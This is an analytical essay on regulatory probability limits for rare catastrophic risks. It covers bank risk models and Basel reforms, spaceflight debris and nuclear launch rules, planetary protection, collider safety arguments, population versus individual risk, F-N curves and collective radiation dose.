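Before the financial crisis, some estimates of the chance of rare losses were too low by a factor of hundreds. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Standard & Poor's had estimated that collateralised debt obligations (securities built from pools of other debts) that it rated AAA had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted. The models had assumed that mortgages in different places would mostly default for separate reasons, but house prices fell across the United States.

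Trading models failed too. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If losses followed a bell curve, even a seven-standard-deviation loss would occur on only about one trading day in three billion years. A faulty model is a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

Supervisors can check a daily VaR fairly quickly, because losses should exceed a 99% VaR on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. They can't check a 99.9% yearly figure this way, just as aircraft makers can't test for one failure in a billion hours. Showing with 99% confidence that a bank's yearly chance of failure is below 0.1% would take about 4,600 years of records without a failure, and records from many banks over the same few decades don't count as independent evidence.

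The Basel Committee's main change for trading, published in 2016, was to replace VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%. If losses follow a bell curve, the two measures require almost the same capital. Even for a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which produces many more extreme losses, expected shortfall is only about 11% higher. The change makes a large difference mainly for portfolios like the earthquake insurer's, and only if the model includes the earthquake. Banks must therefore also calibrate the measure to a period of severe market stress. In 2017 the Committee limited the benefit of internal models more directly, by setting a floor on capital at 72.5% of what its standard formulas require.

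### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test uses a scenario instead of a probability. In early 2009 the Federal Reserve estimated how a deeper recession would affect the 19 largest American bank groups, and found that ten of them needed a total of $75 billion more capital. A stress test can reveal losses to which a model assigns almost no probability, but it covers only the scenarios its designers choose.

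In a reverse stress test, a firm first defines what failure would mean, such as running out of cash within a week. It then looks for events that could cause this, and finally judges how likely they are and whether to change its business. Britain's Financial Services Authority made such tests compulsory for banks and insurers from December 2010.

Northern Rock shows why this can help. In the summer of 2007 the British mortgage bank met its capital requirement comfortably and was planning to raise its dividend. It got only about a quarter of its funding from ordinary savers and borrowed most of the rest in financial markets. When those markets froze that August, it could no longer fund itself, and savers queued to withdraw their money in September. Asking what could stop the bank from funding itself would have revealed this danger, which a calculation of losses on its mortgages would have missed.

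The main advantage is that the firm examines the damage before anyone can drop an event as too improbable. But managers still judge the probability at the end and can dismiss an awkward scenario then, so supervisors need to read the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

### The reforms in late 2026

By the end of September 2025, the final Basel III rules on credit risk applied in about 80% of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions, but the market risk rules, which contain the 97.5% expected shortfall, applied in only about 40%. The EU has applied the other rules since January 2025 and is due to start the market risk rules on 1 January 2027. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a multiplier to offset the market risk rules' effect on capital for three years, unless Parliament or the Council objects (*Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*).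 It said other countries' delays would put EU banks at a disadvantage. The Bank of England issued its final rules in January 2026, according to Forvis Mazars' *Basel III*.

US agencies proposed their version in March 2026. It would remove internal models for credit risk, so the 99.9% formula would no longer help set capital for the largest American banks (RegAlert, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). For market risk, banks would use a standard formula unless supervisors approved the banks' own models, one trading desk at a time (Simpson Thacher, 2026). The Federal Reserve estimated that the package, including a lower surcharge for the largest banks, would cut required capital by $20 billion to $21 billion. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against it, said it would "harm the resilience of banks" (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). The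 record of 2008 is a reason to rely less on banks' own models, but not to lower capital at the same time. The Federal Reserve has scheduled its final vote for 10 December 2026 (Gayed, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve has also changed its stress test, voting 6–1 in September 2026 to invite comments on the scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Outside experts may find errors in the models, but banks that know the scenario in advance can arrange their investments to pass the test while remaining exposed to a different scenario.

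An EU directive amending Solvency II (Directive 2025/2) applies from 30 January 2027. It changes how insurers value long-term promises but keeps the 99.5% level, as Britain did in its own version of the regime. A companion directive requires national authorities to plan for an insurer's failure and lets them transfer its policies to another company or impose losses on its creditors.

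## What probability limits apply to global or irreversible harm?

No government has set a general limit on the probability of a global catastrophe. Existing limits cover a few activities that could hurt people anywhere on Earth or cause irreversible damage, and most of these limits concern spaceflight. Particle colliders have no such limit, although physicists have calculated upper bounds on the chance that one destroys the planet.

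| Harm | Limit | Applies to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and serious injuries among the public | 0.0001 expected | Each launch or re-entry | Binding on US licence holders |
| Death or serious injury of any one person | 1 in a million | Each launch or re-entry | Binding on US licence holders |
| Radiation dose above 25 rem to anyone | 1 in 100,000 | Each US launch of nuclear material | Presidential guideline |
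| Earth microbes contaminating Europa's ocean | 1 in 10,000 | Each mission | International guideline |
| Release of an unsterilised particle from Mars | 1 in a million | Each mission | Design target |
| Destruction of the Earth by a collider | None | | |

### Falling debris

When a dead satellite or rocket stage falls out of orbit, most of it burns up, but tough parts such as titanium fuel tanks can reach the ground. The US government's standard for its own missions is that the chance of a casualty (a death or serious injury) should be below one in 10,000 per re-entry. Engineers predict which pieces will survive and how much ground each one endangers. NASA adds 0.6 metres to the width of each piece to allow for the width of a person, so

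expected casualties = people per square metre × the sum of (√A + 0.6)² over all surviving pieces,

where A is the area of a piece in square metres. The Earth has about 16 people per square kilometre, counting the oceans. A piece of 0.16 square metres endangers one square metre of ground, so a satellite that drops six such pieces passes with 0.000096 expected casualties, and one that drops seven fails. (The real calculation uses the population beneath the satellite's orbit.) An operator who fails can switch to materials that burn up more easily, or steer the satellite into a remote part of the ocean.

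The limits are binding on private companies, which need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, as it stood in August 2026, a company may launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is at most 0.0001 and no individual's risk exceeds one in a million. The calculation covers debris, toxic gas and blast. The same limits apply to each re-entry, and a company disposing of a rocket stage must either meet them or aim for open ocean. If more than 100 people each face a risk of one in a million, the collective limit is stricter.

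An expected casualty count of 0.0001 could mean a one-in-10,000 chance of one casualty or a one-in-a-million chance of 100. The FAA therefore has a separate rule for accidents that could hurt many people. The company must be able to abort the flight, have a vehicle with a good enough record, or show that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause at most 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. A company that chooses the last option can't pass by arguing that the failure is very unlikely, as it could under a de minimis test.

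Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes a plan to relax this rule for vehicles that fall out of orbit uncontrolled. A company could instead show that its vehicle would break up enough to rule out a single event with several expected casualties. The FAA reasons that the fragments would scatter so widely that separate ones are unlikely to hit several people. This reasoning seems right, and the collective limit would still apply. Comments on the proposal close on 9 December 2026, and a broader overhaul of launch licensing is due in 2027 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*).

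### Ten thousand launches a year

Each of these limits applies to a single launch or re-entry. If 200 launches a year each met the collective limit exactly, the expected number of casualties would be one every 50 years. Elon Musk wants SpaceX's Starship to fly as many as 10,000 times a year by 2030, which would raise the expected number to one a year. If every one of those launches also exposed someone living near the site to the individual limit, that person would face a 1% chance of death or serious injury each year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 0.1% annual risk of death alone as the most a worker should tolerate. Actual risks are usually below the launch limits, but the limits don't cap the total risk as the number of launches grows.

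The FAA used to have a cumulative limit on the risk to aircraft from launch debris. Before each launch, it marks out the airspace where debris might fall. It closes the most dangerous part and lets some flights cross the outer part, where the risk is still higher than air traffic controllers would normally accept. Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy*, reports that the limit was 6,412 such crossings in any 12 months. This limit gave the FAA 95% confidence that debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years.

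Those figures imply a risk of about one in ten million per crossing, because 80 years at the cap would mean 513,000 crossings and a 5% chance of at least one accident. With ten times as many crossings a year, the chance over 80 years would be 40%. In June 2026 the FAA removed the cap.

The agency is also under pressure to loosen its other limits. In March 2026, the FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026), written by industry and government representatives, urged it to keep reviewing its risk thresholds and to regulate "only to the extent that safety requires". A review is a good idea, but it should include the number of launches. If launches increase fiftyfold, each one has to become 50 times safer to keep the total risk the same. A yearly cap would make companies and regulators account for the number of launches, but it would also delay some launches or require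 more aircraft to be rerouted.

### Nuclear material

Some spacecraft carry plutonium for heat and electricity, and an accident could scatter it. When NASA launched the Cassini probe in 1997, critics claimed that its plutonium could cause millions of cancers if the probe broke up in the atmosphere. *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, a presidential memorandum of August 2019, sets guidelines for such launches based on the radiation dose to any member of the public.

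| Dose from an accident | Highest probability per mission |
|---|---|
| 25 millirem to 5 rem | 1 in 100 |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 |
| Above 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 |

Five rem (5,000 millirem) is about eight times what an average American receives in a year. Under the linear no-threshold model, it adds about 0.25 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and 25 rem adds 1.25. A one-in-100 chance of 5 rem therefore adds a fatal cancer risk of 25 in a million, while a one-in-10,000 chance of 25 rem adds 1.25 in a million. The guidelines are much stricter about large doses, because the allowed probability falls much faster than the dose rises. But they don't consider how many people receive the dose, so an accident that gave less than 25 millirem to everyone on Earth would fall outside all three bands.

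The memorandum tells officials to "seek to ensure" that missions stay within these figures, "as appropriate". This wording is weaker than the FAA's licence conditions. To check compliance, analysts estimate the dose to the most exposed person in possible accidents from launch onwards. Their report must also give the number of people who might receive more than 5 rem, so that whoever approves the launch sees that figure.

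The same estimates determine who makes the decision. If the chance of a dose between 5 and 25 rem is one in a million or more, an interagency board must review the safety analysis of a government mission. If the chance of a dose above 25 rem is one in a million or more, the launch needs presidential authorisation, which the White House science office can usually give. A mission with a five-in-a-million chance of a dose above 25 rem therefore meets the guideline but still needs White House authorisation. Under a 1977 directive, practically every nuclear launch needed it, according to the American Institute of Physics.

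### Contaminating other worlds

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds but sets no numerical limit. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes guidelines that NASA and the European Space Agency apply to their own missions. For Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, the chance that a mission contaminates the water with a living organism from Earth must be below one in 10,000.

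Microbes from Earth might multiply through Europa's ocean and destroy any life there, and scientists might never be able to tell whether life they found was native. No one would die, but no one could remove the microbes afterwards. In 2003 NASA flew its ageing Galileo probe into Jupiter so that it could never hit Europa.

Mission planners estimate the chance by multiplying a series of factors. Here is an example with invented numbers:

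- 1 million microbes are on the spacecraft at launch
- 1 in 10,000 of them survives the journey and the radiation around Jupiter
- the spacecraft has a 1 in 100 chance of crashing into Europa
- a surviving microbe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being carried down to liquid water
- a microbe that reaches the water has a 1 in 100 chance of multiplying.

The product is one in 100,000, which is within the limit of one in 10,000. The planners can measure the first factor by swabbing the spacecraft, and calculate the chance of a crash from its orbit and reliability. They have almost no data for the last two factors, and if each were ten times higher, the product would be one in 1,000, ten times the limit. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council advised NASA to stop multiplying such guesses and instead ask a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the organisms could survive the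 radiation. COSPAR's 2024 policy still has the one-in-10,000 limit.

COSPAR's early rules dealt with cumulative risk better. In the 1960s, COSPAR allowed a total chance of one in 1,000 of contaminating a planet during the whole period of exploration, and the spacefaring countries divided this among the missions they expected to fly. A country that wanted more missions had to make each one cleaner. The present limit for Europa applies to each mission separately, so 100 missions could together have a 1% chance of contaminating the ocean.

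### Samples from Mars

For samples brought back from Mars, engineers have worked to a target of one in a million. In 2012 a European Science Foundation group endorsed this as the highest acceptable chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle ten nanometres or more across. Ten nanometres is smaller than any known virus. To meet the target, designers seal the samples inside several containers and prevent any outer surface that has touched Mars dust from reaching Earth. NASA's planned capsule had no parachute, because a parachute can fail, and was to hit the desert at full speed with the containers intact.

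The Mars target is stricter mainly because a release could harm people and all other life on Earth. An organism that spread here might be impossible to eradicate, and most of the people at risk would have had no say in the mission. The difference in strictness is also larger than the difference between the two numbers, because the Europa limit covers the whole chain of events up to contamination, whereas the Mars target covers only the release of a particle. To cause harm, the particle must also contain something alive that can survive on Earth and do damage, which most scientists think is very unlikely.

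This last factor greatly affects the expected number of deaths. If a release were certain to kill everyone, a one-in-a-million chance of release would mean about 8,000 expected deaths. If only one release in a million killed everyone, the same chance of release would mean 0.008 expected deaths. Nobody knows whether Mars has any life, so nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth. The target is therefore a convention about containment that can't be derived from the harm.

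Asteroid impacts have always knocked rocks off Mars, and some have landed on Earth, apparently without harm. This offers only limited reassurance about bringing back samples, because most of those rocks spend hundreds of thousands of years or more in space, where radiation could kill organisms able to survive a short trip in a sealed tube.

The American samples remain on Mars for now. The Perseverance rover has been filling tubes since 2021, but an independent review put the cost of retrieving them at up to $11 billion, and in January 2026 Congress declined to fund the existing programme. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, around 2028 and return samples around 2031, so it may be the first country that has to show its containers are good enough. It has said it will follow COSPAR's guidelines, which are not legally binding.

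### Cosmic rays and the Moon

Physicists used a similar comparison with nature to argue that colliders are safe. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary atoms. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. There were good theoretical reasons to think this impossible.

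The cosmic-ray argument is independent of those reasons. Fast nuclei from space have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, some with energies that match or exceed a collider's. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon would no longer exist.

Turning this into a number takes one more step. On the most cautious assumptions of one group of physicists, the Moon has been through about 100,000 times as many relevant collisions as RHIC would produce in ten years. If the chance of disaster at RHIC is p, the Moon should have suffered 100,000 × p disasters on average, and

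chance that the Moon survives = e^(−100,000 × p).

The Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving if p were one in 1,000, so its survival rules out that value. At one in 100,000, it would have had a 37% chance, so its survival would not be surprising. The group used one in 100,000 as its bound, though its less cautious assumptions gave figures as low as two in 100 billion.

A second group worried that the comparison might be unfair, because a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might pass straight through, while one made in a collider's head-on collision could be nearly at rest. It looked instead at cosmic rays colliding with each other in open space. Strangelets made there would eventually slow down, be drawn into new stars and blow them up. From the number of exploding stars astronomers see, the group concluded that ten years of running RHIC had less than a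 two-in-100-million chance of destroying the Earth quickly.

### Kent's objection

The second group called its bound "safe and stringent". The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the world's population, then about six billion:

0.00000002 × 6 billion = 120 expected deaths.

The first group's most cautious bound implied 60,000 expected deaths. Kent argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Since people are generally averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone should count as at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives. The leader of CERN's safety panel replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population. Kent's multiplication is the ordinary expected-value calculation, and anyone who rejects it needs to explain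 why 120 expected deaths should not count when they come from a small chance of killing six billion people.

Kent also caught a plain mistake in the second group's claim that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At a risk of two in a billion a year, the expected number of disasters over that time is one.

To find an acceptable figure, Kent looked at British guidelines for nuclear waste, under which improvements were sought until the yearly risk fell below one in a million. Such accidents would typically kill about five people. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be a billion times lower, or one in 10^15 a year. Counting the people who might live in the next billion years would lower it to one in 10^22.

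The calculation is open to reasonable objections, several of which Kent discusses. It leaves out the benefits of the research. Some physicists preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. Most importantly, 120 is an upper bound on the expected toll, not an estimate of it. Kent thought the true risk was probably zero, and did not dispute that the theoretical arguments might be enough. He objected that officials had told the public the bounds alone were reassuring. The first group withdrew that claim after he criticised it, but he knew of no effort to reauthorise RHIC on the basis of the revised paper.

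RHIC ran from 2000 until February 2026 without destroying anything, which rules out a large risk but says almost nothing about one in 100,000.

### When the safety case may be wrong

A limit of one in 10^15 raises another problem, which is that no argument is reliable enough to show that a risk is so small. Kent had touched on this in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), where he called even a one-in-a-million chance of error "alarmingly high" for a global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked the point out. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

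P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is right. In the exploding-stars argument, this was two in a billion per year of RHIC operation. That argument has about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%. If disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance when the argument fails, the second term, the chance that the argument fails and disaster follows, is 0.003 × 0.001, or three in a million. This is about 1,500 times the reported figure.

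An error rate of one in 10,000 per step is optimistic. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, and a statistical study of medical journals suggested that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all received close scrutiny. In physics, the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded in 1954 with 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. In 2007 a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) blew apart in a test, and Johnson reports that the design and four engineering reviews had all missed "some very simple balance of forces".

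The cosmic-ray argument had a gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that every observer would be on a planet that had survived, even if such disasters were common, so Earth's survival alone can't show that they are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the uncorrected argument.

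The chance of disaster if the safety argument fails is especially uncertain, since many mistakes change a result slightly without overturning it. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate, so they calculate how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being seriously wrong, the chance of disaster given such a mistake must be below 0.15%. They consider it "overly bold" to assume the chance is that low without further argument. Someone who finds the theoretical case against strangelets or lasting black holes convincing could reasonably estimate a far lower chance, though that theory may also be wrong.

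The paper argues that this reasoning would not forbid every act that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but with no mechanism in view, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The German court similarly required a complainant to explain how the disaster would happen. The paper acknowledges that its argument also applies to itself. But even if there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and a reported risk of one in a billion is right, a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

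The practical advice is to have other people repeat the calculations and to build a safety case from several independent arguments. CERN's 2008 case on black holes partly follows this advice. Besides the arguments from evaporation and from white dwarfs and neutron stars, its third argument is that black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have trapped those made by cosmic rays long ago. If each argument had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the same two physicists wrote all three, and the arguments share some physics, so a single mistake could undermine more than one.

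## Does a negligible risk to each person stay negligible across a population?

A negligible risk to each person does not stay negligible across a large population, because the expected number of victims grows with the number of people exposed. If 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, each run a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer from a food additive, the expected number of cases is 330, or nearly five a year. If 50 people living beside a factory each run a risk of one in 10,000, the expected number is 0.005. A regulator with a cutoff for individual risk may act on the factory and ignore the additive, even though the additive would be expected to cause 66,000 times as many cancers.

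In his 2005 article, Adler compares three hazards that each give everyone exposed a one-in-a-million risk of death, so a one-in-a-million cutoff treats them alike. A waste dump affects 10,000 people, a workplace chemical a million, and a contaminant in drinking water 100 million. The chance of at least one death is about 1% for the dump, 63% for the workplace chemical, and practically 100% for the water, where 100 deaths are expected.

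### The case for an individual standard

The main argument is fairness to the people most exposed. A factory's neighbours may bear nearly all of its risk while customers elsewhere get most of the benefit, and a regulator who only counts deaths may decide not to protect the neighbours because there are so few of them. The alternative, which HSE calls an "equity-based criterion", starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

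*Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024) is about the work of Finkel and Johnson (2023), who give the example of 1,000 people who each run a one-in-100 risk. Removing the risk would cost 100 million people $1 each. They say a traditional cost-benefit test would reject the policy. But if the risk is one of death, the policy costs $10 million per death prevented. Some American agencies now value a life at more than that, so they would accept it. With only 500 people at risk, the cost per death prevented doubles to $20 million, and those agencies would reject the policy. Each of the 500 would keep a one-in-100 chance of dying so that other people could save $1 each. Finkel and Johnson would give intolerable risks "paramount, not infinite, weight".

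An individual limit also gives people a guarantee they can understand. An official can tell a woman living near a plant that it adds at most one in 10,000 to her lifetime risk of cancer. She could not judge her own risk if she were told only that the plant is expected to cause 0.005 cancers.

Both arguments support a ceiling on individual risk, but neither justifies a de minimis cutoff, which ignores every risk below some floor. A regulator that overlooks 330 cancers because each person's risk is small does not treat anyone more fairly by doing so.

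A better defence of the floor is that the cost of removing a risk often grows with the number of people exposed too. Suppose a preservative carries a one-in-a-million risk of cancer and replacing it would cost each consumer $50 over a lifetime. Preventing one cancer then costs $50 million, whether a million people eat the preservative or 330 million do. But if the manufacturer could remove the risk with a single $50 million filter, preventing one cancer would cost $50 million with a million consumers and about $150,000 with 330 million. A cutoff for individual risk gives the same result whether the cost grows with the population or stays fixed.

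### Adler's critique

Adler objects to individual-risk tests, first, because they ignore the size of the population and, second, because they rely on frequencies for a type of person who may not exist, such as EPA's most exposed resident. He argues that an official who cares about people's welfare should ask how likely actual people are to die, given everything the official knows. He thinks tests based on frequencies are also hard to justify on moral views that emphasise rights, democracy, or what each person could reasonably accept.

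He also points out that agencies are inconsistent. Injury programmes generally count total deaths, while toxic chemical programmes mostly look at individual risk. A chemical that kills 100 workers through cancer may therefore escape regulation if each worker's risk is small enough, whereas a hazard that causes 100 fatal falls would not.

The complaint about population size is convincing against a floor but weaker against a ceiling, because a regulator without a ceiling might neglect small groups such as the neighbours of the worst ethylene oxide plants. A regulator could also favour such people without a fixed limit. Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. A prioritarian regulator would still count every death, but could spend more to help people whose lives were going badly.

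### Using both standards

In practice regulators mix the two, and Travis and colleagues found that American agencies tolerated less individual risk when more people were exposed. HSE applies its equity criterion at the upper limit and relies mainly on costs and benefits below it. It also sometimes acts on risks below its lower threshold. In the late 1990s gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Great Britain, which is below the one-in-a-million level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. In a population of about 57 million, that was 38 deaths a year. Tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks also faced a higher risk than the average. HSE responded with firm enforcement and publicity.

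Radiation protection needs a limit on individual doses because counting only the total can put too much risk on one person. Suppose repairing a leak would give one worker a dose of 80 millisieverts, and leaving it alone would give 10,000 residents 0.01 millisieverts each. The repair would reduce the total dose from 100 millisieverts to 80. But at a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the worker would take on a risk of one in 250 to spare each resident a risk of one in two million. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) therefore also limits individual doses to prevent "severely inequitable outcomes", according to a passage reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*.

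### F-N curves

For accidents that could kill many people at once, regulators draw a graph called an F-N curve. For each number N, it shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Suppose one kind of accident at a chemical plant would kill ten people and happen about once in 2,000 years, and another would kill 100 and happen about once in 50,000 years. Both kinds count at N = 10, so F is 52 in 100,000 a year. Only the second counts at N = 100, so F falls to 2 in 100,000 a year.

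In 2001, HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. Parliament discussed the danger, and after some improvements ministers judged it barely tolerable. HSE therefore based a general criterion on one political decision, and it warned that the criterion might not suit burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

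HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, extended this single point into a line by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The Dutch guideline for industrial sites was steeper and applied from ten deaths upwards:

British line: F = 0.01 ÷ N

Dutch line: F = 0.001 ÷ N²

| Deaths in one accident | British limit per year | Dutch guideline per year |
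|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The chemical plant above is within the British limit, but its risk is 52 times the Dutch guideline at ten deaths and 200 times the guideline at 100. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the countries, because the British limit was the highest risk that HSE would tolerate, and a company below it still had to satisfy ALARP. HSE's guidance put the "broadly acceptable" level 100 times lower, which matches the Dutch figure for ten deaths.

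### What the slopes mean

F-N curves normally use logarithmic scales, on which the British line has a slope of −1 and the Dutch line a slope of −2. On the British line, an accident that kills 100 people must be ten times rarer than one that kills ten. The limit for each is 0.01 expected deaths a year, so a death counts the same however many other people die with it. On the Dutch line, the larger accident must be 100 times rarer. Its limit is 0.00001 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.0001 for the smaller one, so each death in it counts ten times as much.

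The usual reason for the steeper slope is that a disaster does more damage than the same number of separate deaths. It can overwhelm hospitals and break up a community. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for Dutch local authorities, describes the risk to groups as a measure of social disruption. However, a death is no worse for the victim when 99 other people die too, and money spent preventing one large accident might have prevented more deaths in small ones.

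In its guidance for inspectors, HSE preferred to count expected deaths, because researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra weight by formula. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that decisions about whether a precaution costs too much should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Disruption is a real cost, but it is hard to see why it should grow with the square of the number of deaths. A regulator could estimate that cost directly and add it to the value of the lives lost.

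Even the neutral British line can rank sites wrongly. Take a site whose only possible accident kills exactly 50 people once in 4,000 years. It fails, although it causes just 0.0125 expected deaths a year. A second site lies exactly on the line for every N from one to 1,000. It passes, but its expected deaths are

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 a year,

six times as many. An F-N line is useful for drawing attention to possible disasters, but a regulator shouldn't use it as the only test.

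The Dutch guideline was never as binding as the Dutch limit on individual risk. Councils could depart from it, and since the Environment and Planning Act took effect in 2024 they no longer have to draw the curve. According to LPVL, a review had found that the concept and the graph didn't fit the way officials and citizens thought about danger. The Act instead uses maps that show where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The maps are easier to understand, but on their own they don't show how many people would die or how often. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains that authorities deciding on permits must still consider the chance that ten or more people die, and a notice in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the Dutch municipal gazette, still defines group risk as that chance.

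### Collective dose

Radiation experts have argued about population totals for decades. International standards let a regulator exempt a source if nobody is likely to receive more than about ten microsieverts (one millirem) a year from it. The average person in Britain gets that much from all sources in a day and a half. Such exemptions are meant to keep regulators on "issues of significance, not trivia", according to a seminar presentation published by the Nordic research body NKS.

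On the linear no-threshold model, ten microsieverts adds a fatal cancer risk of one in two million. To find the effect on a population, analysts add up everyone's doses to get the collective dose, measured in man-sieverts. If 330 million people each received ten microsieverts a year, then

collective dose = 330 million × 0.00001 sieverts = 3,300 man-sieverts,

expected deaths = 3,300 × 5% = 165 a year.

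In the 1996 version of its standards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guarded against this result by also limiting the collective dose from a year of the exempted activity to about one man-sievert, unless an assessment showed that exemption was the best option anyway. At ten microsieverts each, 100,000 people would reach that limit, with 0.05 expected deaths among them. The IAEA dropped this second condition in 2014.

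In *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, ICRP advises against calculating cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. It accepts collective dose for comparing ways of protecting a workforce, but thinks the uncertainties are too large to use it to predict deaths. It also says that analysts should point out that the most likely number of deaths is zero when the collective dose is below about 20 man-sieverts.

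The last point is correct for one source but not for many. A source that causes a collective dose of ten man-sieverts has an expected toll of half a death, and the most likely result is zero deaths. A hundred such sources have an expected toll of 50 deaths.

Critics answer that ICRP wants to keep the linear model without accepting its implications. Sumner and Gilmour argue that if there is no safe dose, even small doses may kill some people when enough people receive them. *In defence of collective dose* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2000) concludes that regulators should keep using collective dose for moral, practical and legal reasons. It objects to a system that focuses on individual doses and leaves out the risk to society.

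The critics are right about the logic. A regulator who uses the linear model to show that each person's risk is only one in two million can't reject the same model when someone multiplies that risk by the number of people. Uncertainty about the model doesn't remove the problem. If there were a 50% chance that such doses are harmless and a 50% chance that the linear model is right, the expected number of deaths would still be about 82 a year.

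A small risk to each person could also cause many deaths without anyone being able to detect them. Weinberg suggested calling a dose "beyond demonstrable effect" if science could not show that it does harm, and used 100 millirem a year as an example. If every American received an extra 100 millirem a year, the linear model would predict about 16,500 deaths annually, and there would be no unexposed Americans to compare with.

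ICRP's argument about very long periods is stronger. Some radioactive substances last for tens of thousands of years, and nobody knows how many people will be alive then or whether doctors will be able to cure cancer. ICRP also usefully suggests stating the period and reporting large and small doses separately. Suppose a plant gives 1,000 neighbours one millisievert each and 300 million other people a hundred-thousandth of a millisievert each. The neighbours receive one man-sievert in total and everyone else receives three. A regulator who has both figures can put less confidence in the second without treating it as zero.

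### Many small sources

Small risks also add up for one person. A hundred sources that each add a risk of one in a million give a total of 100 in a million, which is the ceiling EPA usually applies to a single type of plant. If a standard for individual risk is meant to protect the person, it should apply to that total.

Radiation rules account for exposure to multiple sources better than most. ICRP's public dose limit of one millisievert a year covers all regulated sources together except medical treatment, and regulators set lower limits for each source to leave room for others. The IAEA regarded a few tens of microsieverts a year as trivial, but it set the exemption level for each source at ten in case people were exposed to several. A person would need 100 exempt sources, each giving the full ten microsieverts, to reach the public limit.

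Such rules depend on what counts as one source. ICRP warns against splitting a source to escape regulation or combining sources to exaggerate the danger. The philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a similar problem for ignoring small probabilities in general. Under the old Dutch guideline, officials calculated the risk from pipelines and transport routes per kilometre, so a 100-kilometre route could meet the guideline along its whole length and still carry 100 times the risk permitted for one kilometre.

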